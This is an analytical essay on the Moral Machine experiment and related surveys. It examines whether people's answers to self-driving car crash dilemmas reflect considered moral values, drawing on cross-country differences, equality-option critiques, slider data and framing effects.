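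The authors split respondents by each trait in turn, comparing, for instance, the oldest quarter with the youngest and people who earned over $80,000 a year with those who earned under $10,000. In every comparison, both groups leaned the same way on all nine attributes. Even the oldest quarter preferred to spare the young. This may not show that people answer against their own interest, because most users were in their twenties and thirties, so many in the oldest quarter may not have been old.

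"The Moral Machine Experiment" concludes that these individual variations are theoretically important but not essential for policymakers. This is reasonable if policymakers are worried that a rule will please men and anger women, but it doesn't mean that people agree with one another. If men and women both spared the young in 74.5% of their choices, sex would explain none of the variation, yet about a quarter of the choices in each group would still spare the old.

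### What the authors claimed

Awad and colleagues identify strong preferences for sparing humans, sparing more lives and sparing the young, which they say can serve as "building blocks" for discussions of machine ethics. They do not think governments must adopt these preferences. They note that sparing the young conflicts with the German ethics commission's rule against distinctions based on personal features, and they advise policymakers who side with the commission to prepare both an explanation and a response to the public anger when a car sacrifices children. They also warn against treating the data as the final word on what societies want, because the participants were self-selected.

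In their accepted manuscript, the researchers make two sensible cautionary remarks that don't appear in the published article. They describe the preferences for pedestrians and for staying on course as too weak to be fully relevant to policy debates. They also say that opinions may well change once real cars kill identifiable people, and present the Moral Machine as a baseline for measuring that change.

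"The Moral Machine Experiment" says that respondents could weigh all nine attributes or follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car drive on, and it does not claim that they thought hard. But it also expresses the hope that communities will decide what is right and that machines will then "unerringly follow these moral preferences". That would be desirable only if people stood by the preferences on reflection, and the Moral Machine did not collect evidence of whether they do.

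### Whether anyone answered the same dilemma twice

The simplest evidence would come from asking people the same question again, but neither the article nor its supplement reports such a test. Awad and colleagues explain that there were millions of possible dilemmas, so a user was extremely unlikely to see the same one twice, however often they visited.

Their statistical method assumes that a person would answer a dilemma the same way whether it came early or late in the session. To check this, Awad and colleagues calculated the AMCEs separately for each position in a session, from the first dilemma to the thirteenth, and got very similar results. The results were also similar for drawings on the left and right of the screen. The preferences were in the same direction on phones and computers, and in first sessions and the full data.

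These checks rule out some problems, such as fatigue that pushes everyone's answers the same way. They cannot show that individuals are consistent, because they compare averages. In one population, 74.5% of people could always spare the young and the rest always spare the old, so nobody would contradict themselves. In another, each person could choose independently at random each time, with a 74.5% chance of sparing the young. If people in the second population faced the same dilemma twice, 38% would give two different answers (2 × 0.745 × 0.255). Both populations would produce an AMCE of 0.49 at every point in the session.

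A few sessions probably included the same dilemma twice by chance. The supplement's figures imply at most 8,298 different dilemmas about age, and each session included two of them. If the software drew the two independently, they should have been identical in more than 300 of the 2.86 million completed sessions. The authors report no analysis of these pairs, which would show only whether people give the same answer a few minutes later.

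## Whether differences between countries are differences in values

Respondents' sex, income and politics made little difference to their answers on the Moral Machine. Answers varied more between countries, perhaps because people in different cultures hold different considered values, but perhaps also because they were used to different traffic or because the website attracted different kinds of visitors in different places.

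### The three clusters

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues located visitors by their internet addresses and kept the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents. The samples ranged from 101 people to 448,125. For each country the researchers calculated nine AMCEs, one per attribute, and standardised them:

z = (country's AMCE − average across countries) / standard deviation across countries.

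If a country has a z of 1 on age, its respondents favoured the young more than average, by one standard deviation.

Hierarchical clustering groups countries whose nine scores are similar. The algorithm starts with each country as its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters, until all the countries belong to a single tree. Awad and colleagues cut this tree into three large branches.

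| Cluster | Main members | How its respondents differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | Weaker preference for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and places with French ties | Stronger preference for the young, people of higher status, women and the fit; much weaker preference for humans over pets |

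In all three clusters, respondents favoured pedestrians over passengers, and legal over illegal crossing, to about the same degree.

This procedure would sort any data into clusters, so finding clusters proves little. The clusters also broadly match geography and an established map of world cultures, which matters more because the algorithm had no information about either.

### Strength and direction

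On a chart of standardised scores, the Eastern cluster falls below zero on age because people there favoured the young less than people in the average country did. The score can easily be misread as a preference for saving the old.

Ng and Kasneci (2026) re-examined the original AMCEs in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* and found that respondents in each of the 130 countries favoured, on average, the larger group, the younger group and the people of higher status. Awad and colleagues also report that respondents in nearly all countries favoured women.

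The Moral Machine's results website uses another relative scale, on which the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. Japan scores 0.00 on saving more lives, but its AMCE is 0.374, which means Japanese respondents still spared the larger group in about 69% of the relevant dilemmas.

The same scale makes the gap over age look enormous, with China at 0.10 and Mexico at 0.68. Ng and Kasneci's figures imply that the AMCEs behind the scale run from about 0.32 to 0.585, which puts China at roughly 0.35 and Mexico at 0.50. Chinese respondents therefore spared the younger group about 67% of the time and Mexican respondents about 75%. The difference is real, but few people would call it a clash of moral outlooks.

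Standardising also gives every attribute equal influence on the clusters. If countries barely differed over whether the car should stay on course, standardising would make those small differences count as much as large differences over age.

Some of the variation must be due to chance. Respondents answered about 17 dilemmas each on average, of which two or three were about age. A country with 101 respondents would supply around 270 decisions about age, so its AMCE would have a margin of error of about 0.1 either way, more than a third of the distance between the ends of the scale. Small samples tend to produce extreme results, and Ng and Kasneci found that the two highest AMCEs for age came from Guernsey and Réunion, both small territories.

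### What the differences go along with

Chance cannot explain everything, because random errors would not line up with a country's laws or economy. Awad and colleagues found several such patterns:

- Respondents in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving more lives. Those in collectivistic countries had a weaker preference for the young.
- In richer countries and those with a stronger rule of law, respondents were harder on pedestrians who crossed illegally.
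- Where incomes were more unequal, respondents favoured people of higher status more.
- Where women's health and survival compared better with men's, respondents favoured women more.

The researchers also compared how far each country's answers were from American ones with the country's cultural distance from the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of beliefs. The correlation was 0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is substantial for such different questionnaires. But squaring it gives 0.24, so cultural distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how countries rank.

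These results make it hard to argue that the answers are pure noise. Whether the answers reflect considered values depends on why the links exist, which Awad and colleagues say they did not try to determine.

### Do people in different cultures have different considered values?

Preferences about age best support the view that countries differ in their values. Awad and colleagues point out that collectivistic cultures emphasise the respect due to older people. Someone in Tokyo who spares an old man could give that respect as a reason, apply it in the rest of life and still hold to it after hearing objections. Someone in Mexico City could just as thoughtfully give more weight to the years a child has ahead.

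The correlation doesn't show that respondents reasoned this way. Collectivism scores describe whole countries, while the website's visitors were a small and unusual part of each population. A link between national averages may also not hold among individuals.

The result for status is harder to read as a considered value. Awad and colleagues offer two explanations. Daily encounters with inequality may gradually shape people's moral preferences, or egalitarian norms may influence both how much inequality a country tolerates and how its people answer. If the first explanation is right, a respondent who favours executives over homeless people may do so because she is used to seeing executives treated better, and she might well give up the preference once she noticed where it came from. The data fit both explanations, but the second leaves more room for a principle that people endorse.

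Something similar applies to sex. The index of women's health combines life expectancy with the sex ratio at birth, which is skewed where parents abort or kill girls. It makes sense that people in such places favour women less when choosing whom to spare. But concluding that women's lives matter as much as men's gives no one a reason to sacrifice men first, so the stronger preference for women in other countries looks more like a social attitude than a result of that conclusion.

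### Experience of traffic and law

People can share a principle and still disagree about a case because they believe different things about the world. Suppose two women both think that people who knowingly take an unfair risk should bear more of the harm. One lives in a city where the signals work and nearly everyone obeys them, so she infers that a pedestrian crossing on red is reckless. The other lives where drivers ignore the signals and pedestrians cross whenever they can, so she infers that the same pedestrian is an ordinary person trying to get home.

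Awad and colleagues suggest that people in poorer countries are more tolerant of illegal crossing because they have more experience of broken rules and weak punishment. The country clusters hardly differ from one another on illegal crossing, so the differences must lie mostly between countries within the same cluster. This gives the explanation some support, because it suggests that local institutions matter more than broad cultural traditions.

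This explanation has not been tested. The Moral Machine gave respondents no information about how well the signals work on the street in the drawing. A researcher could give this information to respondents in every country and see whether the gap between countries narrows. Richer countries also tend to have stronger rule of law, so the correlations cannot separate the influence of courts and police from the influence of better roads.

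Awad and colleagues conclude that the finding limits how widely one can apply a German guideline. Under that guideline, people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved in it. The conclusion may be too quick, because if the women in the example disagree only about the facts, both could accept the guideline and differ over who created the risk.

Experience of traffic is much less likely to explain the results on pets, age or status, since nothing about French or Brazilian roads seems likely to make people value a dog's life more.

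### Who answered, and how

All of these comparisons use people who chose to visit a website. Rahwan (2018), in *Reporting Summary*, a form published with the article, states that the team had demographic information for about 586,000 of the 2.3 million users. Of the users with demographic information, 27% were female. Visitors may also have differed from the rest of their country's population in ways that varied by country. For example, the site might have spread among engineering students in one country and through the evening news in another.

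Differences between countries in the share of women in the sample have too small an effect to produce the clusters. Men and women differed by only about 0.06 in how much they favoured female characters. If women made up 27% of the sample in one country and 50% in another, that AMCE would differ by 0.23 × 0.06, or about 0.014. None of the six traits the team measured had an effect as large as 0.1, so the same argument applies to age, education, income, politics and religion, as long as these traits have similar effects in every country.

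Awad and colleagues also cite a reweighting analysis as a sign that the data are reliable. In reweighting, researchers count the answers of underrepresented groups more and those of overrepresented groups less, so that the sample matches the population on known traits. If young men made up half of a sample but a tenth of the population, each young man's answers would count a fifth as much as they would unweighted. Reweighting cannot correct for unrecorded traits, such as whatever leads one 60-year-old woman but not another to play a game about fatal crashes.

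Language is another possible source of false differences. Awad and colleagues had bilingual speakers translate the site into nine languages and check the translations by translating them back. They also repeated the clustering using only people who had relied on the drawings and never opened the written descriptions, and found the same clusters. Spain was grouped with Portugal in the Western cluster, not with Spanish-speaking Latin America. Badly translated descriptions therefore cannot explain the pattern. People in different countries could still interpret the same drawing of a "homeless person" or an "executive" differently.

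Some of the differences between countries could also come from careless answering. If a share c of a country's answers were random clicks, each AMCE would shrink to (1 − c) times its true size. To turn Mexico's 0.50 on age into China's 0.35, about 30% more of the Chinese answers would have to be random. But random clicks would weaken every preference by the same proportion, and the Eastern cluster is about as strict as the others on illegal crossing. Carelessness may exaggerate some differences, but it cannot explain why some preferences are weaker in the Eastern cluster while others are equal.

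### Trolley cases in 42 countries

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed a second set of answers from the same website, in which 70,000 people judged three versions of the older trolley problem. In each, a runaway railway car will kill five people unless a man acts. In the switch version, he can flip a switch to send the car onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the loop version, the side track leads back towards the five, so the car stops only because it hits the one person. In the footbridge version, he must push a large person off a bridge into the car's path.

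Averaged across countries, 81% of respondents wanted the man to act in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% on the footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Acceptance of each sacrifice varied considerably between countries, especially on the footbridge. Americans accepted sacrifice much more often than Chinese or Japanese respondents, but the United States is near the high end of the Western range, and China and Japan are near the low end of the Eastern range. Earlier studies that compared only such pairs of countries may therefore have exaggerated the gap between East and West.

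The researchers explain the differences in acceptance partly by relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with a relational mobility score, it correlated with acceptance of the sacrifice at 0.67 in the switch case and 0.64 in the footbridge case. The relationship held after controls for individualism, wealth and religiosity, although a handful of Asian countries accounted for most of it. Earlier research had found that people distrust those who would kill one person to save five, so endorsing the sacrifice could put friendships at risk, which matters more where friends are hard to replace.

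That would be a problem for anyone who wants to infer values from the answers. A person who hides an unpopular opinion to protect her reputation is letting her own interests affect her answer, which Rawls's conditions exclude. Awad and colleagues say social pressure might instead change what people believe and make some ideas unthinkable. Her opinion would then be sincere, though she might never have examined it. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

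Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, looked more directly at the influence of other people's opinions. They asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants how likely they would be to act in switch and footbridge cases, and how many people out of 100 would find the act morally acceptable. The two groups gave similar estimates of what others would accept, but Chinese participants were less willing to act. Jiang and Harvey suggest that the Chinese participants gave more weight to the people who would disapprove, but call this idea speculative. The evidence for it is weak because the Chinese participants were 13 years younger on average and the supporting result was barely statistically significant.

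### A replication in 45 countries

The 42-country study shares the Moral Machine's weakness, since its respondents also chose to visit the site. Of those who completed its survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. For *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues instead recruited people through 140 laboratories in 45 countries. They collected answers from 27,502 participants and sorted the countries into the Moral Machine's three clusters.

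The first experiment tested whether people object more to a killing that requires physical force. Some participants read about pushing a man off a footbridge with a pole, and others about using a switch to make him fall. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated the push less acceptable than the switch by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western.

A further experiment tested whether force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others. The evidence for this was strong in the Western cluster and inconclusive in the other two. These results do not establish a cultural difference, because the team had planned for 1,800 usable participants per cluster and got only 323 in the Eastern one. The team also found no strong link between collectivism and the effects of force and intention, whether they measured collectivism by country or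 by person.

The samples were small largely because strict exclusions removed 80.6% of participants from the main analysis. More than half of all participants already knew dilemmas of this kind. When Bago and colleagues included the excluded participants, most results stayed the same, but strong evidence for the combined effect appeared in the Eastern cluster too, at least in the trolley version.

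One reason for excluding participants was that they reported being confused by the material, as 19.4% did in the Eastern cluster, 12.3% in the Southern and 9.4% in the Western. Bago and colleagues note that some of the scenarios were originally written for Americans. If confusion differs this much even after careful translation, researchers should be wary of treating every weak preference in the Eastern cluster as a moral difference.

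Both projects also mostly reached educated people with internet access. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which indigenous participants from the remote Yalimo valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to favour the greater good. People's opinions may vary more widely than the online surveys captured.

### What agreement and disagreement can show

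Rawls required stable judgments from people judging in good conditions, so agreement across 42 countries is not enough to meet his standard. People who answer quickly may agree for some other reason. Nearly everyone sees the moon as larger near the horizon, for example, but it isn't. Awad and colleagues attribute the shared order of the trolley cases to basic cognitive processes rather than to cultural norms. Such a process might respond to something that matters morally, or it might be a bias common to all of us. Surveying more countries cannot settle which, because a common bias would produce the same agreement there.

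Disagreement between countries shows that at least some people's answers depend on something that varies between societies. It doesn't show that anyone's answer is unconsidered, since two people could think equally hard and reach different reflective equilibria. Whether this influence undermines an answer depends on what it is and whether the person would accept it as a reason. A person might accept respect for elders as a reason, but probably wouldn't accept being used to seeing homeless people ignored.

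A country's average is also a poor guide to any one person's choices, because most of the disagreement about whom a car should spare is between people who live in the same country. In dilemmas about age, Chinese respondents spared the younger group an estimated 67% of the time and Mexican respondents 75%. If each choice is independent, one Chinese and one Mexican respondent would disagree about 41% of the time, compared with about 38% for two Mexican respondents and 44% for two Chinese respondents.

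## What changes when people may choose equal treatment

Users of the Moral Machine could not answer that a car should ignore age and sex. Those who objected to choosing between a boy and an old man had to choose anyway or leave the site. In March 2020, *Nature* published a critique of the experiment on these grounds by the psychologists Bigman and Gray, together with a reply from the Moral Machine team. Bigman and Gray had run surveys with an equality option, which let respondents say the vehicle should treat two groups alike.

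### Adding a third answer

Their first study analysed answers from 2,352 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. The samples roughly matched each country's population in age, sex and ethnicity. The questions were about policy and covered eight of the Moral Machine's nine attributes, leaving out the choice between humans and pets. About half the respondents, picked at random, had to favour one group, for example by answering that cars should kill elderly people to save children. The others could also answer that cars should treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

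When respondents had to choose between children and the elderly, 96.1% saved the children. Among respondents who could also choose equal treatment, 22.2% saved the children, 77.3% chose equal treatment, and 0.5% saved the elderly. When respondents had to choose between women and men, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. Only saving more people remained the most popular answer, though its support fell from 99.6% to 60.0%.

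People can hold consistent views and still produce the drop from 96.1% to 22.2%, just as a voter can prefer one of the two candidates in a run-off and still wish that somebody else had got through. Bigman and Gray assigned people to the two versions at random, so both groups presumably held similar views. That implies that roughly three-quarters of people would save children if they had to choose but would rather have cars treat young and old alike. Among those who took a side even when they could choose equality, 98% still sided with the children. The forced question showed which way people lean on age, but it could not show how few of them want cars to act on that preference.

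So this result gives little support to premise 2 of the central argument, that answers to crash dilemmas change without a reason. Adding an answer option changes the question, so choosing the new option is not an unexplained change of mind. The result raises a separate doubt about the Moral Machine, because a visitor could sincerely give the same answers for years without wanting any car to follow them.

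### Rewording the option

"Treat equally" had an unfair advantage because it was the only answer that did not mention killing, so some respondents may have assumed that nobody would die. Bigman and Gray anticipated this objection and ran a second study with 843 Americans from an online panel. In that study, the equal-treatment answer had the car decide whom to kill and whom to save "without considering whether it is a man or a woman", with the groups changed to match each question.

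Paulo and colleagues give the figures for age and number in their 2024 chapter, after checking with Bigman that the original table for the second study had swapped the results for more and fewer lives:

| Answer | Forced choice (study 1) | "Treat equally" offered (study 1) | Reworded option offered (study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save children over elderly people | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| Treat young and old alike | not offered | 77.3% | 61.1% |
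| Save more lives over fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
| Treat many and few alike | not offered | 39.7% | 17.9% |

After the rewording, a majority still wanted cars to ignore age, and much larger majorities wanted them to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). But 53.1% now wanted cars to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

In the first study, four in ten people wanted cars to treat larger and smaller groups equally, which is odd given that almost nobody wanted to save the smaller group. One likely reason is that "equally" is ambiguous. If every life counts the same, three lives count for more than one, so a respondent could choose the equality option and still expect the car to save the three. The reworded option, under which the car ignores how many people are in each group, is much harder to read this way, and fewer than half as many people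 chose it.

In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two self-driving cars should be allowed on the road. One based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as how many people it would kill and whether it would have to swerve. The other also used people's age, sex and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the car that ignored these personal features.

This figure is impressive, but it doesn't show whether people wanted cars to consider age, because respondents had to accept or reject all the personal features together. Someone who wanted cars to spare children but objected to their sparing the rich would probably have rejected the car that used these features. Only 10.1% chose that car, while 38.8% in the second study wanted cars to save the young. If the two samples held similar views, at least 28.7% of people wanted age to count but turned down a car that counted it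 along with sex and status.

### The reply from the Moral Machine team

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to*, the answer that *Nature* printed alongside the critique, agreed that the method of asking can affect the results. They argued that Bigman and Gray's method had the same problem. An equally valid description of the third answer, they suggested, would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and far fewer people would like the sound of that. They pointed out that the milder rewording in the second study had already reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. (A slip in the printed version turns this into a fall "by 16 percentage points to 27%".)

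The objection is fair, although "indiscriminately kill" is also slanted, since it suggests a reckless car and could even mean that both groups die. The two studies also differed in more than their wording, which makes them harder to compare than the reply implies. About a quarter of the people recruited for the first study were over 58, while those recruited for the second had an average age of 35, so differences between the participants may explain some of the fall.

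Awad and colleagues also argued that Moral Machine users had some way to express a preference for equality. Every dilemma varied at least two attributes, so a user who thought age should not count could have ignored it and decided on other grounds. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have vanished. Instead, it was among the largest, which shows that most users took age into account. But a person who wants cars to ignore age may still fall back on it when forced to choose a victim, as the respondents in Bigman and Gray's forced version apparently did.

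In their reply, Awad and colleagues wrote that the two methods may disagree because they tap a single stable set of preferences in different ways, or because they bring out different parts of preferences that are fragmented, inconsistent and not yet settled. In the first case, researchers need better instruments to measure the values people have, but in the second, people may not have considered values to measure.

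### The sliders

The team also had relevant unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could continue to a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and visitors who thought age should make no difference could set it to the midpoint. At least one slider was moved by 585,531 people, more than 99% of those who saw the page.

Users' most common slider settings confirmed four strong preferences from the dilemmas, for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally. The most common setting was the midpoint for sex, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and whether the car stays on course, all of which had mattered little in the dilemmas too. The only clear mismatch was social status. Users had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas but mostly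 chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas may have exposed a bias against lower-status victims that users would be unhappy to see a car act on.

Paulo and colleagues are not convinced that the sliders were a fair test. The website started each slider where it estimated the visitor's preference to be, based on the dilemmas they had just answered, rather than at the midpoint. People dislike contradicting themselves, so a visitor who had spared the young several times may have left the age slider near the baby. Paulo and colleagues note that many visitors did move the sliders for age and number closer to the middle, but not all the way.

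The starting positions could influence even visitors who don't care about looking consistent, because they may adjust too little from a starting point, like the casino gamblers who priced Slovic's bets. Awad and colleagues repeated their analysis for each slider using only people who had moved it, and found a similar pattern. This check is useful because about two-thirds of people left the least-used slider at the website's estimate. But it doesn't rule out the problem, since people who moved a slider may also have moved it too little.

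The result for status suggests that users' earlier answers had only limited influence on how they set the sliders. In the dilemmas, respondents favoured people of higher status as much as they favoured pedestrians crossing legally, with an AMCE of 0.35 for each. If users had simply tried to be consistent, both preferences should have survived. Instead they kept the preference for people crossing legally and dropped the one for status. They were evidently willing to overrule their own choices when they saw a principle on a slider that they did not accept, which is a small part of the reflection that Rawls had in mind.

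Some of the disagreement over age may also come from how the two surveys measure preferences. A slider records even a slight preference, but Bigman and Gray's question had no answer for people who think age should count a little, perhaps only to break a tie. Such a person would set the slider somewhat towards the baby but might well choose equality over a policy of killing elderly people to save children. The same mild preference would then look like support for the young in one survey and support for equality in the other.

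### Ignoring features, drawing lots and keeping to the lane

The answer "treat equally" does not specify what a car should do. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. Ignoring sex removes one basis for choosing between them, but the car must still either swerve or stay in its lane. Its software could draw lots, which would give each of them a 50% chance of survival, or it could always keep the car in its lane, whoever is in it, in which case the woman would die.

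Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore split the equality option into two parts. The first is impartiality, which they define, following the philosopher Bernard Gert, as not letting certain considerations, here the victims' personal characteristics, influence the decision. The second is a rule for deciding where the car goes. Drawing lots, staying on course and saving the greater number are all impartial in this sense. But staying on course does not give the woman an equal chance, so someone who understands equality as equal chances would reject it.

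The rules' outcomes differ more when the groups differ in size. In the example of the failed brakes, where the car can kill three pedestrians or its one passenger, saving the greater number always kills one person, drawing lots kills two on average, and keeping to the lane always kills three. Keeping to the lane always protects the passenger here, so a rule can favour one kind of road user even if it doesn't depend on who people are.

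Sometimes a single rule is inadequate. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman imagine a car that will kill both a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Staying on course would kill both needlessly, and a lottery over all three options would do so a third of the time. A rule to save the greater number would require the car to swerve but wouldn't settle the direction. Under a sensible policy, the car would rule out the option that kills both and then choose at random between the other two.

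To find out which rules people like, the three researchers gave 102 participants nine crash dilemmas each. Participants could spare a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Each dilemma also offered one impartial rule as a third answer, which was to stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The alternating answer, for example, stated that the car would kill the doctor in some crashes and the homeless person in others, so participants were unlikely to think it saved everyone.

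Participants chose the impartial answer 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant random choice and 61% when it meant alternation. The subject of the dilemma mattered more than what the impartial answer meant. Participants chose impartiality in 90% of dilemmas about sex, 74% of those about status and only 41% of those about age. The researchers report that the other 59% preferred to save the young. Across the earlier surveys and this one, support for treating young and old alike fell from 77% to 61% to 41% as the answer became more explicit about what would happen. The last figure comes from a small sample, with a margin of error of up to ten points, and doesn't prove that most people want cars to favour the young. It does show that the 2020 majority for equality on age was not secure.

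Staying on course may be popular because people want impartiality and see keeping to the lane as the simplest way to get it, or because they object to a car swerving into someone and care little about impartiality. The Moral Machine data favour the first explanation, because staying on course had very little influence there when people had other grounds for a decision. A survey described in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* favours the second, because its participants wanted the car to keep to its lane and brake hard by default, even when another manoeuvre would have led to a better outcome.

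### How many people would draw lots

Researchers have tested drawing lots more directly than other possible meanings of equality. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) told 389 Americans about an empty self-driving car that must hit either one bystander or two. Of these respondents, 67.6% wanted the car to kill the one and 30.6% wanted it to choose at random. In another case, a hospital algorithm could send its only available specialist to a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or to a 59-year-old with an 85% chance, and 51.1% of 372 respondents preferred a random draw. Lotteries seem to appeal most when neither outcome is clearly better, the same situation in which Rawls recommended an impartially arbitrary method.

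Before running these surveys, the researchers tested in a laboratory whether people would draw lots when someone stood to lose. German students earned about €8.70 each at a tedious task, and some of them then had to choose whether to cancel one other person's pay, cancel that of two others, or let a lottery decide. With real money at stake, 46% chose the lottery, compared with 34.6% when the choice was hypothetical. Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that real consequences make lotteries more attractive, but with only about 50 people in each group, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The number of people who chose a lottery is more informative, because they knew they would learn who had lost the money and so could not use the lottery to avoid finding out.

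Older participants were somewhat more likely to choose a random draw. If older people are also more likely to choose equality options in general, the younger sample in Bigman and Gray's second study could explain part of the drop in those choices that Awad and colleagues attributed to wording.

Other surveys have found even more support for chance, but their wording may have increased it. In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rafiee asked Australians about six crashes and reports, without giving percentages, that a random choice was the most popular answer in five. In one of these, the alternatives were killing an innocent cyclist and driving on towards five people crossing illegally. The questionnaire described the random option as an "objective decision system" that would choose only among outcomes that were already justifiable, a description few people would object to. In *Do Moral Robots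 Always Fail?*, a survey of 330 people, respondents considered random decisions the most just and morally right, but slightly more of them said they would prefer decisions that followed ethical rules.

### Which preferences pass both methods

A preference passes the test if people keep it both when a survey lets them choose equal treatment and when they can set a slider to the midpoint.

| Preference | With an equality option | On the sliders |
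|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Kept by 60.0%, then 81.6% | Strong |
| Lawful over unlawful | Equality ahead in study 1, but kept by 53.1% in study 2 | Strong |
| Young over old | Kept by 22.2%, then 38.8% | Strong |
| Higher over lower status | Large majority for equality | Mostly equality |
| Fit over less fit, women over men | Large majorities for equality | Mostly equality |
| Pedestrians over passengers, staying on course over swerving | Equality ahead in study 1 | Mostly equality |

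Only the preference for saving more lives passes clearly, and it also held when Bodenschatz and colleagues offered a lottery instead. The preference for people who obey the law passes narrowly, and only with the reworded option. The preference for sparing humans over pets did well on the sliders, but Bigman and Gray did not ask about it.

The preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of higher status fail both tests. Most people want cars to ignore all three features, and for sex and status they still wanted this when Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman spelled out who would die. That wish is more plausibly a considered value than the preferences the Moral Machine recorded.

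Of the three preferences that the Moral Machine team proposed as building blocks for machine ethics, the preference for sparing the young is the least settled. Almost everyone favours the young when forced to choose, and most slider users did so even when they did not have to. But the share who want a car to act on this preference has ranged from under a quarter to well over half, depending on how researchers described the alternative and whom they asked.

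## How the wording and method of a question change moral answers

Bigman and Gray's two surveys differed in their samples as well as their wording, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of wording. Experiments on framing effects try to do so. A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how someone describes a case or asks about it, while the morally relevant facts stay the same.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example of this wording effect in 1981. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, recount how participants imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, then chose between two programmes. Some read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The rest read that,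 under the same two programmes, either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of those who read about people being saved, 72% chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of those who read about people dying.

Similarly, people are more willing to act in trolley cases when the question uses the word "save" and less willing when it uses "kill". *Moral judgment reloaded*, which presents a set of dilemmas for general use, therefore leaves both words out of the final question. A survey question about the car with failed brakes could also be worded either way: "Should the car swerve to save three pedestrians?" or "Should the car swerve and kill its passenger?"

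### Which changes are morally irrelevant

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, imagines someone whose verdict on the trolley problem changes because they hear it in a Scottish accent. The accent has nothing to do with whether turning the trolley is wrong, so at least one of the verdicts must be mistaken.

Demaree-Cotton is much less sure about changing who acts. In one study she discusses, people were asked whether someone who could save a group of captives by shooting one of them was obliged to do it. Among non-philosophers, 19% said yes when that person was "you" and 53% when it was a man called Jim. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36% saying yes for "you" and 9% for Jim. Demaree-Cotton argues that the two versions differ in content, because respondents know a lot about their own abilities and how they would feel afterwards, and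 nothing about Jim.

Even the "kill" and "save" versions may not contain the same information. In *Judging the morality of utilitarian actions*, Kusev and colleagues note that the usual trolley text describes saving the five workmen by sacrificing the stranger, but not saving the stranger by letting the workmen die. More participants were willing to sacrifice one person for five when they read the full account, according to the Psychonomic Society's *when more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice*. Readers of the short version could have worked out the missing half, but perhaps many didn't. If so, part of the wording effect comes from people overlooking an outcome. This matters less for the Moral Machine, whose drawings mark the deaths on both sides with skulls.

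It is harder to argue that the order in which people read cases should affect their answers. In another study that Demaree-Cotton tabulates, 94% of participants thought it acceptable to turn the trolley when they read that case first, but only 78% did when they had just read about pushing a man off a footbridge. Acceptance of the push barely changed (46% and 48%). Perhaps people who read about the push first noticed that both acts sacrifice one person for five and made their answers consistent, which would give them some reason for answering differently. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, doubt this because psychologists have other explanations, such as the first case drawing attention to a causal link that readers then look for in the next one.

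Training in philosophy does not seem to protect people from framing and order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even people with expertise on the issues in question were as susceptible as others. In their earlier work, which Demaree-Cotton also tabulates, the order of the cases influenced which general principle philosophers accepted. After reading the cases in one order, 62% agreed that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, compared with 46% after the opposite order. This is a difficulty for reflective equilibrium, because the order of the cases can influence both people's judgements and the principles they check them against.

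### How large the wording effect is

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a description in terms of good outcomes, such as lives saved, with an equivalent one in terms of bad outcomes. When different people read the two versions, the groups' mean answers differed by half a standard deviation on average (d = 0.50). If opinions follow a bell curve and people approve of an act when their opinion is above some cut-off, an effect of this size could move approval from 40% to 60%.

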